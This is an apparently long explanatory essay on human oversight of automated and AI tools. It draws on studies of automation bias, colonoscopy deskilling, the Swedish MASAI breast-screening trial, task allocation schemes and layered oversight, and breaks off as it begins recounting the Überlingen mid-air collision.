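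The drop after a breakdown was steepest where the automation had gone from analysing information to choosing actions, with a correlation of −0.90, but that figure seems to rest on just two experiments. Most of the 18 experiments used students, and rank correlations show the direction of an effect but not its size. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict performance in complex workplaces. They share Perrow's view that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so results from a simple laboratory task may not apply to a control room.

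Even if the lumberjack effect were reliable, the decision to automate would also depend on how often the tool fails. Suppose, for illustration, that a tool prevents 2 errors per 1,000 cases while it works, and that staff who have got used to it make 100 extra errors per 1,000 cases when it is down. The tool then prevents more errors than it causes if it is down for less than about 2% of cases.

A machine that keeps running but gives wrong output is harder to notice than one that breaks down. The danger then is complacency, which means checking a machine less because it has usually been right. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the lack of an alert, in place of one's own check. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms (X-ray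 images of the breast) with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

The experimenters had invented the AI and made it wrong far more often than a real product would be, so we can't use these figures to estimate how often radiologists follow bad advice at work. They do show that experience protects people only partly. Training may not fully protect them either. In a trial with 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, those who received some deliberately wrong suggestions from a language model reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

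Sánchez also cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from a machine. Automation bias may therefore be partly an ordinary willingness to take advice, which is useful when the adviser is usually right.

### Do doctors get worse when the tool is off?

The best-known evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced a tool to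 mark suspicious growths on the screen. For a separate trial, the equipment turned the tool on for some days and off for others.

Budzyń and colleagues looked only at colonoscopies done without the tool. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations on tool-free days in the three months after. The confidence interval for the fall is wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. If the fall is real, the doctors were missing adenomas in about one in five of the patients in whom they would previously have found one. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had almost 28 years of experience on average.

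The before-and-after comparison was not randomised. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male, and although Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, other differences may remain. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for American gastroenterologists, adds that the study doesn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the camera. Doctors who hurry find less, so the detection rate might have fallen without any loss of skill if the centres had become busier. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed, from 0.062 to 0.063, so it is unclear how much the lower detection rate would matter to patients.

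Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over 28 years. Scientific American quotes the authors' suggestion that constant exposure can make clinicians "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they decide without AI. That would be a change of habit, which might reverse faster than a loss of skill. Zhou mentions a laboratory study in which people's eyes moved over the picture less when a detection tool was on. A doctor used to waiting for the tool's marker might well search less when the tool is off.

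Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of a detection tool. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) of at least 5 mm.

| | Before the tool | With the tool | After the tool |
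|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first phase and the last in either group. This doesn't contradict the Polish result, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using the tool, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once the tool has gone. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with the tool than without it. If they largely ignored it, they could not have become dependent on it. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, even report that doctors who had trained with such a tool later worked better independently, but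 the study included only six doctors.

The Polish result may also mean that trials overstate the tool's benefit, a problem Zhou says Budzyń and colleagues point out themselves. Trials usually measure that benefit by comparing examinations with and without the tool, and in 20 such trials the detection rate was on average 8 percentage points higher with it. If the same doctors did both kinds of examination, and exposure to the tool had made them 6 points worse without it, three-quarters of the measured benefit would reflect the doctors' decline rather than help from the tool. Zhou replies that nobody can conclude this without checking whether the doctors in each trial's unaided group had been using the tool. That seems right, and the check would be worth doing.

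### How much is a second check worth?

Suppose the vendor of the head-scan tool has improved its model, which now misses 10 of every 200 bleeds instead of 20 (all figures about the hospital are still illustrative). A radiologist who reads every scan by herself misses 10% of bleeds. If her mistakes are unrelated to the model's, she will miss one of the ten bleeds that the model missed, and the hospital could claim that both miss only one bleed in 200.

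Engineers who assess nuclear power stations have long been suspicious of such multiplication. In 1983 Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann published a handbook for the American nuclear regulator that sets out the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, or THERP. It defines five levels of dependence between two tasks. If N is the chance that the second check fails when considered by itself, a formula for each level gives the chance that it fails when the first has already failed. With N at 10%, the results for the hospital are:

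| Dependence | Formula | Chance that she misses a bleed the model missed | Missed by both, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | N | 10% | 1 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 14.5% | about 1.5 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 22.9% | about 2.3 |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 55% | 5.5 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10 |

The formulas describe a mixture of two situations. In one, the second check fails automatically along with the first, and in the other it works as well as it would have by itself. The automatic failure happens one time in 20 under low dependence, one time in seven under moderate dependence, and one time in two under high dependence. Swain and Guttmann chose these proportions by expert judgement, and they were thinking of people in control rooms rather than a radiologist and a model.

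A better second reader may therefore help surprisingly little. Under high dependence, a radiologist who missed only 1% of bleeds when reading alone would still miss about five of the ten that the model missed. If the hospital instead kept its current radiologist and reduced the dependence from high to low, she would miss about one and a half.

An experiment in Sánchez's review gives a rough idea of how large the dependence can be. Ten readers from Britain's breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without prompts and 39% with them, so their miss rate rose from 29% to 61%. For a reader who misses 29% alone, THERP's formula for high dependence gives a miss rate of 64.5%, close to the measured 61%. The experiment had only ten readers and deliberately included many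 AI errors, so the level in ordinary work could be quite different.

The tool may still be worth having. Without it, the radiologist would miss 20 of the 200 bleeds. Even if she depended on it completely, she would miss only 10, provided she accepted every correct flag. But about half of this model's flags are false, and she may get used to dismissing them. If she wrongly dismissed 5% of the 190 correct flags, she would miss another nine or ten bleeds, about as many as she would miss by never looking at an unflagged scan.

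### Why two readers miss the same bleed

A radiologist and a model can make the same mistake even if the radiologist doesn't rely on the model, because both look at the same images. A thin layer of blood against the skull is hard for both of them to tell from bone, and a second radiologist would have the same difficulty. The emergency doctor might not, because he can see that the patient is getting drowsier, which no scan shows.

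Trust adds to this. The breast-screening experiment shows its effect fairly clearly, because the same readers saw the same images with and without prompts, so the difficulty of the images can't explain the difference. A radiologist who looks at the scan before seeing the model's result avoids most of this influence, but loses the time the highlighting would have saved.

Time pressure can cause a radiologist to miss the same bleeds as the model, even if she is sceptical of it. The scans the model didn't flag, including all those with bleeds it missed, come last on her list and get whatever time is left. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, point out that an organisation can keep human review in name while its reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to do it properly.

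Rarity may be the hardest cause to remove. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered pictures for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. The hospital's 4,000 scans include 200 bleeds. The model leaves 3,610 scans unflagged, and ten of those show bleeding, so the radiologist has to read about 360 unflagged scans for every bleed she can find.

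A better model makes this worse. Suppose the vendor cuts the model's misses from ten to two. The radiologist then has to read about 1,800 unflagged scans for each bleed. If her attention suffered and she missed 30% of them instead of 10%, the bleeds missed by both would fall from 1 to 0.6, rather than to 0.2. Patients would still be safer, but half the possible improvement would be lost.

People also learn very little from rare faults. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance is justified. Every uneventful week increases reliance, and serious failures may be too rare to correct it. They propose this as a mechanism and do not measure it, but it fits the safety driver in Tempe, who had good reason to expect that nothing would happen in the next few minutes.

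### Are people and machines better together?

Gaube and colleagues distinguish several ways human oversight can be effective. One is that the overseer catches some of the machine's errors. A more demanding standard is synergy, where the person and machine together do better than either would alone. Advertisers of AI products often take synergy for granted.

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (by 0.64 standard deviations) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (by 0.23). They outperformed the better of the two only when people were better at the task than the AI. The results were also worse for tasks that involved deciding something than for tasks that involved creating something.

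The clinicians in the 1989 test by Dawes, Faust and Meehl showed the same pattern, with a formula in place of the AI. So did the 50 physicians in a trial that Sánchez describes, who worked through difficult written cases. Those who could consult GPT-4, a language model, scored 76%, those who couldn't scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Nobody measured why the physicians gained almost nothing from a model that was better at diagnosis than they were.

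These results show that adding a person to a good machine doesn't necessarily improve its performance, but they don't show that a hospital would be safer without the physician. Vaccaro and colleagues measured average performance, and a person might make a system slightly less accurate on average while preventing the one error in 1,000 that kills somebody. In nearly all the experiments, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion, which is only one way to combine the two. In the written cases, as in the studies of formulas, someone had already gathered the relevant facts.

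Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argued in 2022 that people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies cause harm, because the promise of oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed algorithm and to blame front-line staff when it goes wrong. He would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that it is suitable and that people can actually oversee it.

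A weak human check is better than none if adding it changes nothing else, as a defender of oversight rules could point out. But if a regulator allows a tool only because a radiologist will review its output, and the radiologist catches half as many errors as the regulator assumed, the weak check has helped put the tool into use. Green's argument therefore depends on how often officials would have refused an algorithm without a human reviewer to point to, which he doesn't measure. His demand for evidence seems reasonable either way, since a hospital can test how many errors its radiologists catch.

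### Approving what an AI agent does

Programmers now do this kind of reviewing regularly. By default, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approve 93% of these requests.

That figure can't show whether people have become complacent, because a careless user and a careful one can approve the same share of requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 would do harm. One user barely reads them and refuses 70 at random, which on average stops fewer than one of the harmful ten. Another reads every request and refuses all ten, along with 60 that are harmless but not what he wanted. Both have approved 93%. Telling them apart requires knowing which requests were harmful. Airports solve a similar problem by inserting fictitious weapons into X-ray images of luggage and recording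 whether the screener notices.

A month earlier, Anthropic had published figures on how users' habits change with experience. New users let the agent work without asking for permission in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have become careless about single steps, or they may have found it works better to watch the whole task and step in when it goes wrong. Watching works better for some mistakes than others, because a programmer who interrupts can usually undo a bad edit but can't restore a deleted database without a backup.

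On most programming teams, a colleague also reviews each change before it becomes part of the product. AI has increased the number of changes much faster than the number of reviewers. Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, reported in July 2025 that teams with heavy AI use completed 98% more changes and that reviews took 91% longer. The teams compared may differ in other ways, and most of the review time may be spent waiting. In a survey that Sonar published in January 2026, 96% of developers said they did not fully trust AI-written code to be correct, but only 48% said they always checked it before adding it to a project. Sonar sells tools for checking code, so it benefits from this distrust, but the gap between the two answers is large.

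Code reviewers have an advantage over radiologists because they can run the program and see whether it works. Automated tests are also unaffected by fatigue or misplaced trust. They are much less independent, though, if the model that wrote the code also wrote the tests, because any misunderstanding of the task will probably carry over into the tests.

### Checks that worked

The strongest evidence for human review with AI comes from Swedish breast screening. According to Sánchez, the MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to the usual reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, with 44% less reading work. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000, against 1.76), so the radiologists don't seem to have missed other cancers while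 finding the extra ones.

These radiologists had a narrow question, and the AI marked where to look on the image, so they could check each mark quickly. The physicians with GPT-4 received a fluent diagnosis, and checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez suggests this may explain why the results differed, but no trial has tested it. The Swedish programme also kept a second radiologist for the women the AI rated most at risk, and the trial can't separate the effect of the second reader from the effect of the marks.

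Sometimes nobody in the reviewer's position could have caught the problem. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model from the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers later compared its warnings with the records of 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors had seen the alerts one patient at a time, so they couldn't tell whether a false alert was one of a few or one of thousands. The researchers had no better judgement, but they had all the alerts and knew which patients had become ill. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight, as opposed to oversight of single outputs in real time. Here it found the problem, but only after many hospitals had been using the model.

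Single decisions can also go right under terrible conditions. In September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm, and he was right, because the system had registered sunlight on clouds as rocket engines. He had several advantages over the radiologist with an unflagged scan. He knew that the system was new and didn't fully trust it. He expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, and the ground radars, which didn't depend on the satellites, showed nothing. The alarm was also loud and extraordinary, so he could not have missed it. His superiors later reprimanded him for not keeping up the log.

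## How should tasks be divided between people and machines?

The organisers of the Swedish breast-screening trial decided in advance which mammograms needed two radiologists, which needed one, and when a radiologist would see the software's marks. Their plan was a hybrid arrangement, meaning a designed division of tasks, authority and responsibility between people and automated systems. Engineers and psychologists have been looking for a general way to make such divisions since the early 1950s.

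### Giving each task to whoever does it better

In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that listed the strengths of people and machines. People were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, remembering a great deal for a long time, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and using judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, calculating, and doing many things at once. Engineers turned the list into a method in which they go through a job task by task and assign each task to whichever does it better, a person or a machine.

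By the 1951 list, a radiologist should look for bleeding on head scans and a computer should sort the reading list. A current list would differ because software has become good at recognising patterns. In the earlier illustration, the improved model missed 10 of 200 bleeds and a radiologist reading alone missed 20, so a designer using such a list would now give the whole search to the model. But the radiologist would catch some of the 10 bleeds the model missed, and a designer who assigns each task to either a person or a machine never considers having both do it.

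The psychologist Nehemiah Jordan made a deeper objection in 1963. He argued that if we can describe what a person does precisely enough to compare it with a machine, an engineer can usually build a machine that does it better. Dividing tasks by comparison will therefore leave people with fewer and fewer of them. Jordan thought that people and machines complement each other and should not be compared. The list is still useful for ruling out poor assignments, such as asking a radiologist to count each scanner's flags by hand.

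### How much the machine does at each stage

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who studied remotely controlled undersea vehicles at MIT, proposed a ten-level scale in 1978 for how a person and a computer share a task. In the wording that later became standard, the person does everything at level 1. At level 4 the computer suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a set time. From level 7 upwards the computer acts first, and the levels differ mainly in how much it tells the person afterwards. At level 10 it makes every decision and acts without involving the person.

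In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens pointed out that a machine can do a lot at one stage of a task and little at another. They graded four stages separately: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and doing it. The head-scan tool comes out roughly like this:

| Stage | What happens at the hospital | Degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The archive forwards scans to the model | High |
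| Analysing it | The model calculates a probability and highlights regions | High, though a radiologist also reads the scan |
| Deciding which scan comes next | The software reorders the list, and the radiologist can change it | About level 7 |
| Deciding whether there is bleeding | The model suggests an answer with its flag | About level 4 |
| Deciding on treatment | The emergency doctor decides | Level 1 |
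| Acting | The radiologist telephones, and the doctor treats the patient | Low |

The grades depend on how the hospital uses the tool. The earlier hospital with no radiologist at night uses the same software, but there the model's output in effect determines who goes home. A vendor who advertised the tool as "level 4" would be describing its use at only one of these hospitals.

Parasuraman and colleagues advised designers choosing a level of automation to ask first how each level would affect people's workload, awareness, complacency and skills, and then how reliable the machine is and how serious its mistakes would be. They thought a reliable machine could do most of the gathering and analysing, but recommended less automation of decisions where a mistake could be very serious. Linda Onnasch and colleagues later pooled experiments on breakdowns, and the results weakly support this advice.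 Under this advice, the hospital could let the tool analyse every scan but shouldn't let it discharge anyone.

The levels are less helpful once a designer has chosen one. Two tools at level 4 can differ in whether the radiologist can tell what a suggestion is based on or notice that suggestions have stopped appearing. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended that the American military stop using levels of autonomy to guide its designs.

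### Why the remaining work changes

Sidney Dekker and the cognitive engineer David Woods attacked the whole approach in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002). "MABA-MABA" is an old joke about Fitts's list and stands for "men are better at, machines are better at". Automating a task changes how people do the rest of their work and creates new tasks, but Dekker and Woods argued that engineers who use such lists assume the other tasks will stay the same. The strengths and weaknesses that the engineers compared beforehand may therefore no longer be the relevant ones.

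Before the hospital bought its tool, the radiologist read scans and reported on them. Now she also has to judge whether each flag is real, record why she dismissed it, track how long unflagged scans have been waiting, notice if the tool stops working and find out what the latest update changed. Bainbridge complained that designers leave operators with whatever tasks the designers can't automate. The radiologist's new tasks are worse in one respect, because nobody listed them or chose to give them to her.

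Even a simple replacement can have this effect. When hospitals replaced X-ray film with digital archives, doctors no longer had to walk to the radiology department to see an image. They had also talked to radiologists on those visits, which was never a task that an engineer could assign. Bruce Reiner and colleagues reported in 1999 that doctors at a Baltimore hospital consulted radiologists in person much less often after the change.

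*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which people moved from doing a job to overseeing it. Specialists in psychology and computer science checked an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they looked at borderline cases or at the kinds of answer the AI tended to get wrong. The workshops were small and had an artificial time limit, so they can't show how graders would behave over a whole term. But they do illustrate the objection, because people who could grade well still had to work out what good checking would involve.

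Parasuraman and colleagues had already made part of Dekker and Woods's point in 2000, when they wrote that automation changes human activity rather than simply replacing it. Their questions about workload and skills are an attempt to predict those changes. The objection is stronger against Fitts's method, which has no step for considering how automation will change people's work. The objection also leaves open what a designer should do instead. Dekker and Woods suggested focusing less on who does what and more on how people and machines can work together.

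### Designing for people and machines that depend on each other

*Coactive Design* (2014), by the roboticist Matthew Johnson and colleagues, turns that answer into a procedure. Designers list the tasks and what each one requires. For every requirement, they mark whether each party can meet it alone, alone but not reliably, only with help, or not at all. Then they mark whether the other party could make the work faster or more reliable. This second set of marks is the main advance on Fitts, because it records where two imperfect parties could support each other.

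Wherever help would be useful, the designers work out what each party must be able to observe about the other, what it must be able to predict, and how it can redirect the other's work. The radiologist can find most bleeds alone and the model could make her more reliable, so the hospital would go through these needs one by one:

- She has to see whether the model has analysed a scan, as well as what it found.
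- She has to be able to predict where it will do badly. Gaube and colleagues list scans blurred by movement, scans taken after surgery and harmless calcium deposits among the likely trouble spots.
- She needs a way to redirect it, for example by moving a scan up the list herself or by switching off the flags from a faulty scanner.

If the software had access to the patient's notes, it could also warn that a scan shows the aftermath of an operation and that its probability estimate is unreliable. A designer working from Fitts's list would have no reason to give it that access.

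Johnson's team used coactive design to prepare for a 2013 virtual robotics competition run by DARPA, the American military research agency. Operators had to guide a simulated humanoid robot over a poor connection, and the team came first. That is encouraging, but we can't tell from one win how much was due to the method and how much to good programmers.

Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) offer a quicker approach in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*. They drew up 14 rules of thumb from a review of 120 articles and revised them after eight practitioners, and then another thirteen, used them to evaluate real designs. Several of the rules address problems the hospital already has.

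One approach is to make technology no more assertive than necessary. Jalaeian and colleagues rank displays by how assertive they are. The least assertive only show information. Next come those that highlight, recommend or interrupt, followed by "hard stops" that block the user's work and "takeovers" that act without the user. They class any software that filters information or draws an inference as at least moderately assertive, so even an unobtrusive flag can mislead. The software lock suggested earlier for cases with unexamined scans is a hard stop. It seems justified because it depends on a plain fact about the case, not on the model's output, so it should rarely be wrong.

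Another rule is that a display should reveal when the automated system's output no longer matches what is happening, even if the system can't detect this itself. Often this only requires showing the output next to information from another source. If the reading list showed how many scans each scanner had taken tonight and how many the model had analysed, the forgotten second scanner would appear as "40 taken, 0 analysed".

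A third rule is that people must have time to become more involved when they need to. They should be able to manage the task, if necessary, without relying fully on the automation. This rule is expensive to follow, because a hospital that buys the tool to employ fewer radiologists at night would have to give up that saving. Jalaeian and colleagues also say that users must be able to take full control, which raises the separate question of who should prevail in a disagreement.

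They acknowledge that their rules still need empirical testing. The practitioners judged whether designs followed the rules, but nobody measured whether following them led to fewer mistakes. The rules also mostly concern displays, which cannot make up for a shortage of staff.

### When to send a case to a person

The methods so far divide a job by type of task. A hospital can also divide the work case by case, letting the machine handle some scans alone and sending the rest to a person. In 1970 the computer scientist C. K. Chow worked out when a program that recognises characters should decline to answer, given a fixed penalty for declining. In 2018 David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel extended the idea to allow for mistakes by the person who takes over, and called it learning to defer. The basic rule is to send a case to a person when the person's expected loss, plus the cost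 of their time, is smaller than the machine's expected loss.

Suppose the hospital is considering whether the model could clear some scans without a radiologist. Let p be the probability that a scan shows bleeding, L the loss from a missed bleed, m the share of bleeds that the radiologist misses and c the cost of her time. If the model clears the scan, the expected loss is pL. If she reads it, the expected loss is pmL, plus c. So the hospital should send her the scan when

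pmL + c < pL, which is the same as p > c / (L(1 − m))

For simplicity, this calculation leaves out false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that a missed bleed is as bad as the cost of 500 readings and that she misses 10% of bleeds. The threshold is then 1/450, or about 0.22%. The last column of the table shows what happens if she actually misses 60%.

| Probability of bleeding | Loss if the model clears it | Loss if she reads it and misses 10% | Loss if she reads it and misses 60% |
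|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 2 | 7 |
| 0.4% | 2 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.3 |

If the miss rate is 10%, she should read the first two scans and leave the third to the model. If it is 60%, the threshold rises to 0.5% and reading the second scan is no longer worth her time.

But the hospital measured the 10% when she was reading every scan, including many with large and obvious bleeds. Under the rule she sees only the scans that the model couldn't classify, and these may well be hard for her too. A rate of 60% is plausible, since readers with AI prompts in the British experiment described earlier missed 61% of the cancers that the AI had missed. Referral could also make her better at finding bleeds. If the model cleared most of the normal scans, a larger share of those she read would show bleeds, and people miss a smaller share of targets when targets are common. She might also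 be more alert, since participants in the grading workshops preferred borderline cases.

The hospital therefore has to measure the radiologist's miss rate on the scans referred to her. If it then moves the threshold, she will get a different set of scans and her miss rate may change again. The same problem affects a model trained to defer, because it learns about her mistakes from readings she made before the model started choosing her cases.

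The rule also depends on p being accurate. If the model gives a scan a probability of 0.05% because it fails to detect a thin layer of blood against the skull, the rule will keep that scan from the one person who might have seen the blood. Scans from the forgotten scanner have no p, so the hospital needs to decide in advance that any scan without one goes to a person.

### Swedish breast screening as a tested arrangement

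The Swedish MASAI trial tested a cautious division of this kind. In ordinary Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the alternative in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, and each score was meant to cover roughly a tenth of examinations. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which in practice made up 7.2% of the total.

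So the software decided only who got a second reader, and never cleared a woman by itself. If it produced no score, two radiologists read the examination as usual. Software failures caused this 342 times. A missing result therefore led to more human attention, whereas at the hospital with the forgotten scanner it leads to less.

The radiologists could see the risk score from the start, but they were supposed to read the images before turning on the software's marks. Hernström and colleagues explain that they showed the score deliberately, to make radiologists less ready to recall women with low scores, and so reduce false alarms, and to make them look harder at high-scoring examinations, and so reduce misses. They knew that how cases are sorted changes the reader's error rate, and tried to use this.

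The table combines their results with the final count of interval cancers (cancers found between a normal screening and the next one) from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
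| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

With AI support, radiologists found 29% more cancers, with far fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. They also often disagreed with the software. They were instructed to recall women with about the top 1% of risk scores unless the finding was obviously false, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women.

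Interval cancers were the trial's main outcome, because they include cancers that the readers missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate with AI support was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a rate up to 20% higher, so the arrangement passed. The trial did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers, although Lund University claimed "fewer missed cancer cases" in its headline. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, describes the reduction as non-significant.

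Gommers and colleagues found a significant rise in sensitivity, from 73.8% (262 of 355 cancers) to 80.5% (338 of 420). Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Most of the rise comes from the 76 additional cancers found at screening, since there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the additional cancers might otherwise have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Still, there is reason to think a good share of them mattered, because 53 of the 76 were invasive and the number of low-grade cancers still confined to the milk ducts did not rise.

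A less obvious weakness of the comparison is that the same 16 radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to choose which. If working with AI made them worse without it, as some researchers suspect happened in Polish colonoscopy, the group without AI would have worse results than ordinary screening. Sánchez gives results for the first 80,000 or so women, when radiologists were finding 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without. Subtracting those women's results from the final totals gives about 7 per 1,000 with AI and 4.5 without among the remaining women. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists had learned to use the software and come to trust it more, which could explain the rise with AI. The fall without AI is consistent with a loss of skill, but it is based on only about 60 cancers and could easily be chance.

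Two other studies divided the work differently and found much smaller gains than the 29% in MASAI. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that in ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, the radiologists couldn't see the AI's results, and examinations above a certain score went to a joint meeting even if no radiologist had picked them out. Hernström and colleagues report that one radiologist plus AI found about 4–5% more cancers in this study than two radiologists did, and they give the same range for a Hungarian study that used AI alongside double reading. The studies used different software, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from the way the work was divided.

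Much of this may not carry over even to breast screening elsewhere. MASAI used one make of mammography machine and one AI product, in a country that recalls unusually few women. All but two of the radiologists had more than five years' experience of screening. The trial recruited for only 20 months, which is a short time for studying habits.

The head-scan hospital is even less like Swedish screening. The Swedish organisers started with two readers, so they could remove one and still have a radiologist look at every image, but the hospital has only one reader at night. A growing bleed also can't wait a few days for a joint meeting, as a mammogram can. The hospital could most safely borrow the principle that a missing score means more human attention, though it would have to pay for the staff to provide it. If the software failed in all the Swedish clinics at once, they would need about 80%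 more readings until someone repaired it, and clinics that had cut their staff to match the lower workload could not provide them.

### Three layers of oversight

Somebody also has to check whether a chosen division of tasks still works a year later. A radiologist can't easily do this while reading scans, because she sees one case at a time. Gaube and colleagues therefore separate the task layer, where people and AI do the work, from the oversight around it, which they split into at least three layers. They describe this arrangement in detail for AI used on head scans.

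In the real-time layer, the radiologist checks individual outputs and can override them before anyone acts on them. In the systemic layer, senior radiologists, safety staff and system designers look at patterns over weeks or months, such as changes in how often the tool raises alerts or how often radiologists reject them. They can restrict the tool, change the protocol or have the vendor retrain the model. In the compliance layer, regulators and compliance officers check whether the hospital's use of the tool complies with the law and the contract, and can order changes or withdraw approval.

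Each layer can catch something that the others would probably miss. The radiologist can catch a false flag on a calcium deposit. The forgotten scanner is hard for her to notice, but it would stand out in a monthly table of flags per scanner. The hospital that sends patients home when no flag appears might have normal monthly figures, so seeing that problem would take someone who knows what the tool is approved for.

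The layers describe roles, so one person can work in several. A radiologist who overrides a flag is acting in the real-time layer, and if she then reports that the tool has got five similar scans wrong this month, she is also contributing to the systemic one. For this to work, she needs to report to somebody with the authority to restrict the tool. Gaube and colleagues ask more generally whether overseers can get the right information, notice the important part, interpret it correctly and act, and whether they have a workable action available. A senior radiologist with an excellent dashboard but no power to suspend the tool would lack the fourth of these, the ability to act.

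Gaube and colleagues also turned the scheme into a form that organisations can fill in, and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automatic insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, filling in the form revealed that two people were officially overseeing the same system and that each might leave the work to the other. These exercises show that people can use the form to find gaps on paper, but nobody has yet compared hospitals that use it with hospitals that don't.

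The layers also depend on one another more than they appear to in a diagram. Many of the cases the senior radiologists see are ones where the radiologist and the model disagreed. If both miss the same thin bleed, there is no disagreement to record, and the monthly figures look better than they should. To find such cases, the hospital would have to give someone time to re-read a random sample of unflagged scans or trace patients who came back with a bleed after being sent home.

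## Who decides when people and machines disagree, and how does control change hands?

A radiologist who disagrees with the model usually has time to take a second look, but two airline crews near Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance, had about half a minute to resolve a conflict between a machine's instructions and an air traffic controller's. It was late in the evening of 1 July 2002. One crew was flying cargo in a Boeing 757, and the other was taking 60 passengers from Moscow to Barcelona in a Tupolev. Both aircraft were at 36,000 feet and heading for the same point.

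Both had TCAS, a system that tracks nearby aircraft and, if it predicts a collision, tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. It works independently of air traffic control, so the controller in Zurich who was responsible for both aircraft could not see its advice. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, reconstructs what happened:

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
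|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
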